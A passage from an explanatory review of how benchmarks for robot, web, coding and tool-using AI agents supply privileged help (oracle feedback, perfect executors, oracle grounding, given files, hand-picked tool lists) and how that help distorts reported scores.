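### Success messages and self-correction

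Several earlier benchmarks gave agents the kind of feedback that Wei and colleagues treat as an oracle. According to their comparison, two household tasks in EmbodiedBench return text about whether an action succeeded or was valid, and EmbodiedEval also reports whether each action succeeded. RoboGraph returns failures to the agent as symbols instead of images. In ALFRED, an older benchmark, the simulator registers failed actions, but the models its developers tested saw only images. Scores from benchmarks with success messages may be inflated, but subtracting 6.8 to 12.4 points would not reliably correct them, because the value of a message depends on the tasks and on how often actions fail.

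Wei and colleagues withheld such messages because the software that moves real robots rarely reports why an action failed. This will not hold for every robot or every message. A gripper with a pressure sensor could detect that it is holding nothing, so "the grasp failed" would be ordinary feedback for a robot with that sensor, but few robots could report that a plate is clean without looking at it.

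Researchers who study language models ran into the same problem in 2023. Some had reported that a model could improve its answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that two of the methods, RCI and Reflexion, relied on the correct answers to guide the review. If the model's current answer was right, the program kept it. If it was wrong, the model tried again. Under this rule a score can rise but never fall:

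final score = initial score + share of questions first answered wrongly and then corrected

Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with the correct answers and then without them. In the second case, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep an answer. The table shows accuracy after up to two rounds of review on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

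| | First answer | Reviewed with correct answers | Reviewed without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Results got worse in every case where they had previously improved. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning.

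Even the gains in the middle column are weak evidence that reviewing helps. GPT-3.5 first got 24.2% of the everyday-knowledge questions in CommonSenseQA wrong, and the assisted review corrected 57% of those errors. Each question has five options, so guessing at random among those not yet ruled out would correct half of the errors in two rounds.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, found the problem in many other studies. Some used correct answers during the review, and others began with a weak prompt that was easy to improve on. The survey also describes tasks where reviewing works, such as listing politicians born in New York, because feedback is easy to generate.

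A household robot has an advantage over a model that rereads its own arithmetic, because each action produces new images. When Wei and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B reflect on the images from before and after every action, its success rate rose from 18.5% to 22.7% without any correct labels. The stopping rule in the 2023 experiments is otherwise the same as their perfect stopping, but Wei and colleagues present theirs as a diagnosis and keep it out of the ranking.

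### Why test a planner with a perfect executor?

Pointing at a cup is harder than naming it, but both modes of SCOPER-bench keep the perfect executor. Once the agent has pointed anywhere on the cup, the grasp succeeds unless the benchmark has planned a failure. Wei and colleagues chose this because, if every agent's skills work the same way, any failure must be due to the planner. A real robot could drop a cup because of its plan, its camera or its fingers. The researchers accept that their design gives up realistic motor control and contact.

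*LERa* (2025), which is about revising a robot's plan after something goes wrong, makes the same trade. It uses correct initial plans and "oracle agents" to keep other errors out of the results. (Oracle agents are not always perfect. When nothing in the scene had changed, these completed every task in two simulators but only about 75% in ALFRED, partly because of bugs in the simulator.)

This is a good reason to use a perfect executor when comparing planners, and some evidence suggests the comparison carries over to real images. Wei and colleagues took 2,387 decision points from recordings of real robots and asked each model for the next skill call. The ten models ranked much as they had in the simulator, with a tau of 0.87. But no robot moved in this test, and each decision followed a correct history, so the models never had to deal with the effects of their own earlier mistakes.

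The score is a much weaker guide to how many chores a robot would finish. Suppose a task needs ten physical actions and a real executor performs each one correctly 95% of the time. If one mistake ruins the task, about 60% of perfect plans succeed (0.95^10), so a planner that scores 42% with the perfect executor would finish about 25% of tasks. The twin tasks matter because a robot that notices mistakes and retries would finish some of the tasks it would otherwise fail.

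*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which a simulated robot and a person share household tasks, and researchers can choose between perfect and learned skills. Removing the perfect skills and privileged perception lowered performance. Without this help, the best language models completed 30% of tasks, while people could solve 93%. A later paper, *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), still used privileged perception and perfect skills in its PARTNR experiments, which it lists as a limitation.

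Ready-made skills can also change how planners compare. In *Embodied Skill Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gained 52 points when given skills for acting and perceiving, along with notes from experience, while Claude Opus 5 gained 20 and Kimi-K3 gained 19. With this help, all three scored between 62% and 64%. Subtracting the gains gives scores without help of 10% to 12% for GPT-5.6 Sol and more than 40% for the other two. The help is privileged if the finished robot won't have the same skills.

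### The right object, and still a failure

Learned executors can fail even when they have the right object. Many are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2026) studies how such robots respond when asked for one particular cup among several. The user supplies about five photographs of the cup. Software finds the best match in the camera image, tints it red and changes "my cup" in the instruction to "the red cup". The model itself is unchanged. This marking is not privileged, because a user could provide the photographs. It would be privileged if the evaluators had drawn it from the simulator's records.

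In a simulated task with a pen holder, the marking raised success from 8.5% to 60.3%. The robot moved the correct pen holder in 89.2% of episodes, so in more than a quarter of all episodes it moved the right object and still failed. With a cup and straw, the robot moved the correct cup every time but completed only 75.6% of episodes. Success also depended on the form of the marking. On one simulated arm, tinting the whole object gave 83.5% success, while points, arrows and numbered labels gave between 28% and 36%.

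Lee and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. In the simulations that included the pen holder, 37.6% of episodes failed. In 86.9% of those failures, or about a third of all episodes, the marking was correct but the arm failed to complete the movement. On a physical arm, the marked system succeeded in 80.0% of trials when it only had to select an object and 58.8% when it had to pick one up and put it somewhere. About half of the failures there happened despite correct marking, and in the other half the object identified as the target differed between cameras. SCOPER-bench's executor rules out the movement failures.

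A change that helps in simulation may also do nothing for a real robot, or do harm. In *AnchorVLA4D*, Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model with and without readings of the robot's own position and posture. The readings raised simulated success from 40.6% to 51.0%, but on a real robot opening a drawer, success fell from 60% to 50%. They suggest that the readings let the model memorise movements from its small set of real demonstrations instead of looking at the drawer. The evidence is weak because each real-world task had only ten trials, so the drop amounts to a single trial. The readings also aren't privileged information, since real robots have them. Still, the result is a reason to repeat simulated comparisons on hardware, with far more than ten trials, before relying on them.

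Physical robots have nonetheless done much better recently than a score of 42% might suggest. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 12 tasks, such as folding a towel, opening a drawer and putting a battery into a remote control, ten times each. It succeeded in 103 of the 120 trials. After an exploration phase in which it built up reusable skills, it succeeded in 113, although its successes at removing a string from a needle fell from seven to five. These tasks are shorter than most of SCOPER-bench's, and each trial could last up to an hour. Pressing a button took nearly 18 minutes on average before the exploration and 9 minutes after it. SCOPER-bench limits the number of calls but not the time, so its scores don't reflect how long the robot takes.

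## Web agents told which page element to use

A web agent books flights, fills in forms or looks things up by operating a browser. Like a household robot's planner, it has to decide what to do next and which object to do it to. On a web page, that object is an element, such as a button, link or text field, and one page can contain hundreds. Researchers have tested what happens when a person picks the element for the agent. Other tests provide some of this help less visibly, for example by cutting the page down to the area around the right element.

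### From an intention to a click

At each step, the agent receives the task, its earlier actions and some view of the current page. The view may be a screenshot, the page's HTML code or its accessibility tree, a structured list of elements that the browser generates for screen readers and similar software. The agent's reply has to amount to an action with three parts:

action = (element, operation, value)

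On a truck-rental site, the action might be (the pick-up date field, type, 12/10/2023). A click needs no value.

*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) introduces an agent called SeeAct that works in two steps. First, GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that accepts images, is given a screenshot and writes a description of the next action, such as "click the Find Your Truck button". The agent then has to match that description to one element of the page, a step called grounding. Simple text processing can usually extract the operation and the value from the description, so most of the difficulty is in finding the element.

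Researchers tested SeeAct on Mind2Web, a 2023 dataset of more than 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites. People had carried out each task, taking about seven actions on average. The dataset holds a copy of the page before every action, so an agent can be tested offline. A step succeeds if the agent chooses the same element, operation and value as the person did, and a task succeeds only if all its steps do.

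### A person in place of the grounding stage

In oracle grounding, a human annotator read GPT-4V's description and picked the element it meant. A wrong description still led to a failed step, so the score measured the decisions alone. (Evaluators can also use the recorded answer for this. Röder, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents*, trained a classifier to judge whether a description matched the recorded element, and it was right about 86% of the time.)

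Zheng and colleagues compared the human annotators with three automatic methods. The best of these had GPT-4V choose from a list of elements.

| | Person grounds | Best automatic method | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded pages, per step: new tasks | 61.9% | 39.1% | 22.8 |
| Recorded pages, per step: new websites | 65.0% | 32.7% | 32.3 |
| Recorded pages, per step: new subject areas | 62.1% | 42.0% | 20.1 |
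| Live websites, per whole task | 51.1% | 37.8% | 13.3 |

The SeeAct paper's conclusion reports a gap of 20 to 25 points between results with and without the annotator's help, and a success rate of about 50% on live websites with that help. The gap can't be subtracted from the success rate, because it was measured per step on recorded pages, while the success rate is per task. Subtracting would suggest that SeeAct completes 25% to 30% of live tasks without the annotator, but it completed 37.8%. With the annotator's help, it completed 12 more of the 90 live tasks. On recorded pages from new websites, the per-step gap was larger than 20 to 25 points.

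Step success rates don't convert simply into task success rates. If every step succeeded 62% of the time, independently of the rest, an agent would complete about 3.5% of seven-step tasks (0.62^7). With oracle grounding, SeeAct completed 13.3% of tasks on recorded pages, presumably because failures cluster in the difficult tasks. On live sites, it could also take a different route or correct an earlier action, which probably made each grounding error less likely to make the task fail. Errors still added up, since the gap between oracle and automatic grounding was wider on longer tasks.

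SeeAct's users would not have had an annotator to choose page elements for it, so 37.8% is the better estimate of what it could do for them. The gap between that and 51.1% showed how much a better grounding method might add. Even the lower figure came from supervised runs on tasks that needed no login. A person checked each action before it took effect and stopped any that might do harm, such as placing an order.

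### Shortlists of elements

Mind2Web pages have roughly 500 to 600 elements on average, even after cleaning. SeeAct's best automatic method used a small ranking model to pick the 50 it ranked most relevant, then gave them to GPT-4V in groups of up to 17, with "none" as another option. This shortlist removes most of the search from the task. It isn't privileged help, because the ranking model uses only the task and the page, and a finished product could include the same model. The shortlist would be privileged if the evaluators added the right element whenever the ranking model missed it.

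As a diagnostic test, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, gave four language models lists of ten possible actions, each with one correct action. The models chose correctly 49% of the time on average, compared with 10% for random guessing. When the researchers showed the models the page each action would lead to, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53% to 73%. In real use, an agent cannot see those pages before it acts.

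Some agents try several actions and then return to the best one. On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on replica websites, one such agent raised GPT-4o's success rate from 15.0% to 19.2%. Chae and colleagues trained a model to predict the outcomes of actions instead of trying them, which raised success from 12.8% to 16.6%. Trying actions out is harmless on a replica, but on a real airline's site it could mean buying a non-refundable ticket, so the ability to rewind is also privileged help on tasks with irreversible steps.

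A shortlist can also make an agent look worse than it is. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SeeClick*, note that the ranking step removes about 20% of the correct elements, so the agent cannot choose them. Chae and colleagues compared results for an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo with and without the filter. On new tasks, the agent got 45.1% of steps right with the filter and 62.8% without it. Its whole-task success rate was 4.8% with the filter and 15.3% without it.

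The missing elements probably don't explain the whole difference. Without the filter, the agent chose the right element 78.3% of the time. Losing a fifth of those would leave about 63%, but the score with the filter was 50.6%. Chae and colleagues took the filtered results from an earlier paper and ran the unfiltered agent themselves, so other differences between the two set-ups may have contributed. The filter still handicapped the agent, and the part of the difference it caused is an elicitation gap.

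Röder and colleagues found a less obvious drawback when they gave SeeAct's planner the list of elements before it decided what to do. SeeAct divides a page into sections and considers each one separately. In the section that contained the recorded element, the list raised GPT-4o's rate of fully correct actions from 62.9% to 69.6%. But an agent in use doesn't know which section that is. When GPT-4o had to choose among its proposals from the whole page, the list lowered its accuracy from 54.3% to 51.0%. With the list, the models found something plausible in almost every section, so they had more wrong options to reject. Gemini 1.5 Pro's final accuracy rose from 38.6% to 42.2%, so the effect depends on the model.

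### Numbered boxes on the page

Another common aid is to draw a numbered box around each candidate element in the screenshot, so that the agent can answer "12" instead of working out the element's coordinates. Drawing the boxes requires the page's code or a separate program that detects elements.

With the numbered boxes, GPT-4V got between 13.9% and 23.7% of steps right in tests by Zheng and colleagues, about half its rate with the text list. They examined 100 cases in which the model had described the right action but chosen the wrong element. In 54, the intended element had no labelled box and GPT-4V made up a label. In the other 46, it could identify the element but matched it with the wrong number. A low score with numbered boxes may therefore be weak evidence of whether a model could operate the page by other means.

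When Röder and colleagues outlined the candidates in red, the results again varied by model. In the section with the recorded element, GPT-4o's rate of correct actions rose from 62.9% to 67.5%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 52.9% to 48.5%. The agent still has to choose when all the candidates are boxed. Boxing only the right element would be like using a simulator's records to find the right cup and tint it for a robot.

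### Correct histories and cropped screenshots

In Mind2Web's offline test, agents also don't need to notice and undo their own mistakes. The test scores each step separately and supplies the recorded history up to that point. If an agent chooses the wrong date at step two, it still begins step three on the page that the human reached with the right date. If that were its only mistake in a seven-step task, it would get 86% of the steps right, though a user would have ended up with the wrong booking. The correct history may also make the next action easier to guess, because once the destination and dates are filled in, the search button is the obvious choice.

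Cheng and colleagues introduced a further aid when they prepared the same data for SeeClick, an agent that works from screenshots alone. Mind2Web's screenshots cover the entire page and can be 1,920 pixels wide and 12,000 high, or about eleven ordinary screens. Images that large were impractical for the vision models of the time, so Cheng and colleagues cut them to 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. When the target wasn't near the top of the page, they cropped the image at random around the target.

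The target's position within the crop was random, so SeeClick still had to find it. But it never had to scroll, or to infer that the target was further down the page. Only someone who already knows the correct element can make such a crop, so it is privileged help for any agent that has to scroll for itself. A fairer test would start at the top of the page and count scrolling as an action.

Even with the crops, SeeClick got only 25.5% of steps right on new tasks. MindAct, an agent that read HTML and chose from a shortlist, got 52.0%. Cheng and colleagues reasonably attribute SeeClick's lower score to the difficulty of predicting coordinates, but the two agents also received different kinds of help.

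### Tests that accept only one route

Offline tests also have the opposite fault, which mattered more for whole tasks. They count an action as wrong if it differs from the recorded one, even if it would have worked. Zheng and colleagues ran four agents on 90 tasks, first on the recorded pages and then on live websites, where a person judged whether the agent had completed the task. The researchers updated dates and replaced tasks that no longer worked.

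| Whole tasks completed | Recorded pages | Live websites |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5, trained on Mind2Web | 4.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct, automatic grounding | 3.3% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, a person grounds | 13.3% | 51.1% |

All four did better on live websites, although there they had to live with their mistakes. The penalty for taking a different route had outweighed the benefit of a correct history. It also affected the order. FLAN-T5, a small model that had trained on the recorded actions, beat GPT-4 offline and lost to it live. (The live difference was only four tasks, so it is weak evidence about those two models in particular.)

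Röder and colleagues classified the errors that Gemini 1.5 Pro made in one test run. In 39.2% of cases, the action was a sensible alternative, such as opening the Nike brand page instead of the "Shoes" category when the task was to buy Nike shoes. Another 11.4% involved filters used differently or in a different order, such as colour before size. Only 21.5% were clear reasoning failures. When the researchers accepted some of the alternatives as correct, scores rose by up to 8.3%. Their method could find only actions that appeared elsewhere in the same recording, so a more complete set of alternatives would probably have raised scores further.

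### From recorded pages to live websites

Recorded solutions also go out of date. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) checked 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated solutions. The paper introduced Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Agents can take any route to complete a task, and people judged the results in the main comparison. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. Four other agents, including SeeAct, completed between 28% and 31%.

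These results were far below the success rates of around 90% that some developers had reported on WebVoyager, an older test on live websites. Xue and colleagues showed that an agent could complete 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks just by searching Google and opening one of the results, compared with 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. In the main comparison, they gave every agent the address of the right website and told it not to use Google. Having the address is a small help because the agent doesn't have to find a suitable site. The researchers also excluded sites with strong bot protection, which would have stopped agents for reasons unrelated to their ability to use a page.

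Scores have risen a lot since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web for a model that uses only screenshots. GPT-5.4 is older than GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the household tests. Steel's *Online-Mind2Web*, a table of published results, lists an agent from the company Browser Use at 97.0%, with a caution that OpenAI used a different judge, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. When Xue and colleagues had language models grade the Operator runs that people had scored at 61.3%, a judge based on o4-mini gave 58.3% and one based on GPT-4o gave 71.8%. The benchmark's organisers now ask for o4-mini, according to OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard*. The gap of about ten points between the GPT-4o judge and the human graders is still much smaller than the rise from 61.3% to 92.8%, so most of that rise is probably real.

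Small models can work from screenshots too. MolmoWeb, from the research institute Ai2, does so without the page's code or accessibility tree. Its 8-billion-parameter version outperforms agents that use the much larger GPT-4o to choose from numbered boxes.

### How much does the page structure help?

Gou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do*, come close to a controlled comparison. They kept the same planning model but replaced the list of elements with UGround, a model they trained on 10 million elements from websites and Android apps to turn a written description into a point on the screenshot. The comparison includes phone tests, where the list came from the phone's equivalent of a page structure.

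| Test and planner | List of elements | Numbered boxes | Screenshot and UGround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, recorded, GPT-4 (right element) | 42.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% |
| AndroidControl, recorded, GPT-4 (right step) | 42.1% | – | 46.2% |
| Mind2Web-Live, GPT-4 (whole task) | 21.1% | – | 23.1% |
| Mind2Web-Live, GPT-4o (whole task) | 22.1% | – | 19.2% |
| AndroidWorld, GPT-4 (whole task) | 30.6% | 25.4% | 31.0% |

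The list gave no consistent advantage. Mind2Web-Live has only about 100 tasks, so each difference there is only two or three tasks. Gou and colleagues also took the results for lists and boxes from earlier papers, whose agents used different prompts and commands, so the comparison is less controlled than an ablation.

The benefit of the list depends heavily on which grounding model would replace it. On Mind2Web, GPT-4 chose the right element only 29.6% of the time when SeeClick did the grounding. Its accuracy with the list was 12.7 points higher than with SeeClick but 2.5 points lower than with UGround. With UGround, most of the remaining errors came from the planner, which often described the wrong element.

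On AndroidControl, GPT-4 with UGround scored 58.0% when the test supplied written instructions for each step, such as "set the hours to 6", up from 46.2% without them. A user who could write those instructions would already have planned the task.

More recent comparisons of scaffolds are harder to interpret. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40.0% of Online-Mind2Web with the Browser-Use scaffold and 36.7% with SeeAct. Browser-Use completed ten more tasks but cost more than six times as much, and the scaffolds differ in many ways besides how they present the page. OpenAI reports 67.3% for GPT-5.4 on WebArena-Verified with both the DOM and screenshots, but comparing that with the 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web wouldn't show what the DOM added, because the benchmarks are different.

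### When the accessibility tree is ordinary input

The browser builds the accessibility tree without knowing the task, and the tree lists the wrong elements along with the right one. Like the DOM, it is ordinary input for an agent that can read it when deployed, but privileged for one that receives only an image of the screen, such as an agent controlling a remote computer by video. It can also be privileged outside the browser, because such structured text is hard to obtain for iOS and desktop applications, as Cheng and colleagues point out.

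The accessibility tree an agent gets in a test should also be about as good as the ones it will get on real websites. Gou and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of the home pages of the top million websites, which found that 95.9% had accessibility errors, such as images without descriptions or form fields without labels. The average was 56.8 errors per page. A test on carefully labelled replica sites could therefore overstate how well an agent that relies on the tree would do on real sites, even though the browser supplies a tree in both cases.

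An agent can also shorten the tree itself. In *Region4Web* (Kwon and Lee, 2026), small models divide the tree into regions such as menus and product lists, and the agent's language model decides which regions to read in full. On WebArena, this cut the text GPT-5.1 read at each step by 30% and raised its success rate from 45.2% to 47.5%, although it did worse on two of the five kinds of site. Unlike the older shortlist, this method lets the agent request the full page if the regions it chose aren't enough. The method doesn't require the answer, so the higher score fairly measures an agent that includes it.

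Other agents write a script for the whole task instead of choosing elements one at a time. In a system Microsoft describes, this costs an average of $2.37 with GPT-5.4, and other agents can then reuse the script. For a company that repeats the same task every week, a saved script is part of the deployment conditions. But if the claim is about websites the agent has never used, a script that already works on the test site is privileged scaffolding, because someone has already found the elements.

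## Software agents given the right files and a short list of tools

A software agent has to find the faulty code before fixing it, and an office agent has to find the right tool before using it. Evaluators can do this search in advance by providing the files that need editing, or a list with few tools besides the right ones. This resembles shortlisting the elements of a web page, but the collections are larger. A software project can have thousands of files, and a company's agent may have access to hundreds of tools.

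### The files changed in the real fix

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which became the standard test of software repair, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task consists of an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the project's code from before the developers dealt with it. The model writes a patch, a set of lines to add and remove, and succeeds if the patched code passes the project's tests. The projects average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, and the developers' fixes changed an average of 1.7 files and 33 lines.

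No model of that time could read so much code at once, so the researchers selected part of it in two ways. In one setting, BM25, a standard keyword search, picked the files that best matched the issue. In the "oracle" setting, the model received the files the developers had edited. Claude 2, the best model, resolved 1.96% of the issues with keyword search and 4.8% with the oracle. Jimenez and colleagues call the oracle setting "less realistic" because an engineer may not know beforehand which files to change.

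The assistance gap was only 2.8 points, but the help more than doubled the score. Poor search probably explains most of it. Claude 2 did best with the shortest prompts, in which the keyword search had included at least one of the right files for only 35% of tasks. If Claude 2 had resolved 4.8% of those tasks and none of the others, it would have scored 1.7%, close to the real result. (This is a rough estimate, because issues whose files are easy to find may also be easier to fix.)

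Irrelevant code also lowered scores. Longer prompts included at least one of the right files for up to 58% of tasks, yet Claude 2's score fell to 1.22%. When the researchers showed only the edited lines of the oracle files and 15 lines on either side, its score rose from 4.8% to 5.9%.

These scores are out of date because Claude 2 wrote each patch in a single reply, whereas current agents search the project, open files and run tests themselves. But some benchmarks still offer a choice between searching for the right files and being given them. *SWE-Opt* (2026), which tests whether models can make code run faster, has one setting with keyword search and another in which the model receives the files that the developer's patch changed.

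Knowing where to edit can still help an agent a great deal if it also knows what the code should do. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 pairs of correct signals on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. It resolved 29.1% of tasks when given the edit locations and the regression tests, but 80.0% when a test that reproduced the bug replaced the regression tests. When they supplied all five of their signals, the success rate was at least 97% for every combination of model and benchmark they tried.

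An agent can obtain some of this information without seeing the answer. Li and colleagues also had a stronger model look for the edit locations this way and pass its findings to a weaker model. On three sets of Python tasks, this raised the weaker model's success rate by 6 to 12 points. A reproduction test written by the stronger model raised the rate by 24 to 28 points. Neither form of help is privileged if the product includes both models.

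### Detailed reports and short requests

The issues in SWE-bench average 195 words. Requests to coding assistants are often much shorter, so the benchmark may give the agent details that it won't have in use. In *Saving SWE-Bench*, Garg, Steenhoek and Huang (2025) examined how developers write to a chat-based coding agent and rewrote formal issue reports in that style. They concluded that the formal versions overestimated some models' abilities, in relative terms, by more than 50% on public benchmarks and by about 10% to 16% on a private one.

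Li and colleagues think a reproduction test helps so much because it defines the failure precisely, while descriptions in ordinary language are often ambiguous. A long report that includes the steps to trigger a bug provides some of the same precision.

Whether the details are privileged depends on the product. A 195-word report is ordinary input for coding agents that work through issues posted by users, but it is extra help for an assistant in a chat window. A short request can also make the task unfairly hard if the tests check behaviour that only the long report described.

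A request can reveal which tools to use, as well as the bug. For example, "Use the calendar search, then the update function" names the tools and their order, which leaves the agent little to work out. *MCP-Bench* (2025) therefore includes versions of its tasks that omit tool names and steps, and it adds more than 100 irrelevant tools to every task.

### Why ten tools are easier than a thousand

A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as one that searches a calendar or sends an email. The agent usually sees each tool's name, description and required inputs. Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server.

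Suppose a user asks an agent to move a meeting and notify the attendees. If the only tools are "find event", "update event" and "email attendees", the list is almost a plan. With hundreds of tools, the agent may have to search for candidates, choose between two calendars and reject a room-booking tool that looks relevant. Tool descriptions also take up space in the prompt. In *Tool-Schema Compression Enables Agentic RAG Under Constrained Context Budgets* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy stayed at about 77% from 50 to 300 tools. At about 494 tools, the descriptions no longer fit into the 200,000 tokens the model could read at once, and accuracy fell to zero. With a more compact description format, the model still worked with 800 tools.

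Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, measured searching and rejecting separately. On 150 tasks, they first offered each of four models about eight tools, including all those the task needed. They then offered tools without that guarantee, using a search program that compared the request with the descriptions of 1,168 tools and selected the closest 4, 8, 16 or 32. They also offered one model all 1,168 at once. The last column of the table shows the share of tasks for which the model had every tool it needed, or an equivalent.

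| Tools offered | Haiku | Kimi | MiniMax | Qwen | Needed tools present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8, chosen for the task | 37.3% | 42.7% | 44.0% | 54.0% | 100% |
| 4 found by search | 16.7% | 21.3% | 18.0% | 22.7% | 36.7% |
| 8 found by search | 21.3% | 24.7% | 24.0% | 30.7% | 48.0% |
| 16 found by search | 24.0% | 33.3% | 31.3% | 38.0% | 62.7% |
| 32 found by search | 28.7% | 34.7% | 36.7% | 40.0% | 75.3% |
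| All 1,168 | – | – | 36.0% | – | 100% |

The first and third rows have the same number of tools, so the difference between them comes from the search, which lowered MiniMax's score by 20 points. The first and last rows both include every needed tool, so the difference between them comes from the many irrelevant tools, which lowered MiniMax's score by 8 points. With 150 tasks, chance could explain a drop of that size. When a needed tool was missing, the models succeeded in only 1 of 1,905 attempts.

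The hand-picked list also widened the measured gaps between models. Qwen led Haiku by 16.7 points with the chosen tools and by 6.0 points when the search supplied four. The stronger a model was with the right tools, the more it lost when the search failed to provide them. Kamiński and colleagues keep the chosen tools in their main ranking because they want to compare models, not search programs. They say the ranking doesn't transfer to a product whose agent has to find its own tools.

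### Conflicting results on longer lists

Other tests confirm that irrelevant tools can lower scores. In *HumanMCP* (2026), three small models had to pick the right tool for each of 500 requests, and each lost 9 to 10 points as the list grew from 10 tools to 100. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 98.4% to 88.2%. At those rates, the chance of getting five such choices right in a row would fall from about 92% to 53%. *MCP-Universe* (2025) connected unrelated servers to bring the total to 94 tools. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on navigation tasks halved, from 22.2% to 11.1%, while GPT-4.1's success rate on financial tasks fell only from 40% to 35%.

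However, longer tool lists don't always reduce accuracy. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared lists of only the relevant tools with lists of 128 tools. With the longer lists, average accuracy fell by 2.3 points when models made structured calls and rose by 5.5 points when they called the tools by writing code. With 31 tasks per condition, neither change is strong evidence of an effect.

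*ToolMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turned the steps of worked mathematics solutions into tools and then added five distracting ones. GPT-5 stayed at 99.2%, but it called a tool on only about 4% of the problems and still scored 99.0% after the researchers removed all the right tools. Its result therefore shows that it could do the mathematics unaided, and is almost no evidence of how well it chooses from a list. GPT-4o-mini, which used tools on 86% of the problems, scored 2.6 points lower with the distractors.

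The contents of a tool list can matter more than its length. In *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark on natural hazards and other earth science, agents scored 9.8 points lower with 170 tools than with six, and used 19% more tokens. Scores did not fall steadily as the list grew. Extra tools offered other ways to analyse the same data, with different assumptions about units or averages, and agents sometimes combined their outputs as though they were comparable. The six tools did general jobs such as reading files, searching and running Python. Anyone could choose them without knowing the answer to a particular task, so the short list was good design rather than privileged help.

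### Tasks lost as the set of tools grew

In real use, an agent's set of tools also changes after deployment. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested how adding more tools, skills or helper agents affects an agent's performance on tasks it could already do. Skills are written procedures that the agent can look up, and helper agents are specialists, for instance in email or databases, to which a lead agent can delegate work.

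The researchers took 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks, EnterpriseOps-Gym and Agents' Last Exam, and divided them into stages, adding the most commonly needed tools first. Each task entered at the earliest stage that had everything it required. The agent then repeated the task at later stages with the same model, the same instructions and no memory of earlier attempts, so that only the size of the collection changed.

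Their measure of loss is backward transfer. For each group of tasks, it compares the pass rate at the last stage with the pass rate when the group first appeared:

change = pass rate at the last stage − pass rate at introduction

The benchmark averages this over all the groups except the last, giving larger groups more weight. A negative result means the agent does worse on old tasks than it did before. Ke and colleagues report the result as a relative change, so a fall from 40% to 30% would be −25%.

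The largest drop in the paper's results was 34.7%, when helper agents were added on Agents' Last Exam. The largest drops for tools and skills were 5.3% and 4.0%. (An overview figure in the same paper gives larger drops, including 46.4% for helper agents.) The 34.7% can't be in percentage points, because the agent passed only about 4% to 5% of these tasks. If a 5% pass rate fell by 34.7%, it would end at about 3.3%, a difference of one or two tasks in a run. Adding helper agents may well have lowered the pass rate, but readers could take 34.7% to mean a much larger drop than was possible from such a low starting point.

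Ke and colleagues also examined how the losses on EnterpriseOps-Gym happened. Mostly, the lead agent had stopped calling some of the helpers it had used when it succeeded, rather than switching to the new ones.

A hand-picked list of tools does not always help. In the same study, agents passed 26.0% of the office tasks in EnterpriseOps-Gym when they had only the tools marked as necessary for each task, and 30.2% when they had the full catalogue. They used 2.8 times as many tokens with the catalogue. Ke and colleagues suggest that the agents benefited from the extra options. An agent might, for example, check a customer's record with a tool that the reference solution never used. The narrow list was privileged because somebody had derived it from the solutions, but it lowered the score, so an evaluator who adjusted the result downward to offset the extra help would have corrected in the wrong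 direction.

### A better scaffold is not privileged help

All the help described so far depends on knowing something about the task's solution. Scaffolds also differ in ordinary quality, and those differences can be just as large. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares three scaffolds across five models on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that can require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting. Another has a planner, an actor that carries out the plan and a rater that checks progress. The third writes a complete plan before executing it.

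On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 84% of questions correctly with the planner, actor and rater and 56% with ReAct. Starace reports this 28-point gap as the largest within one model. The figure excludes attempts that failed because of a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. If those attempts count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so the 28-point gap reflects differences in both the control loop and the tools.

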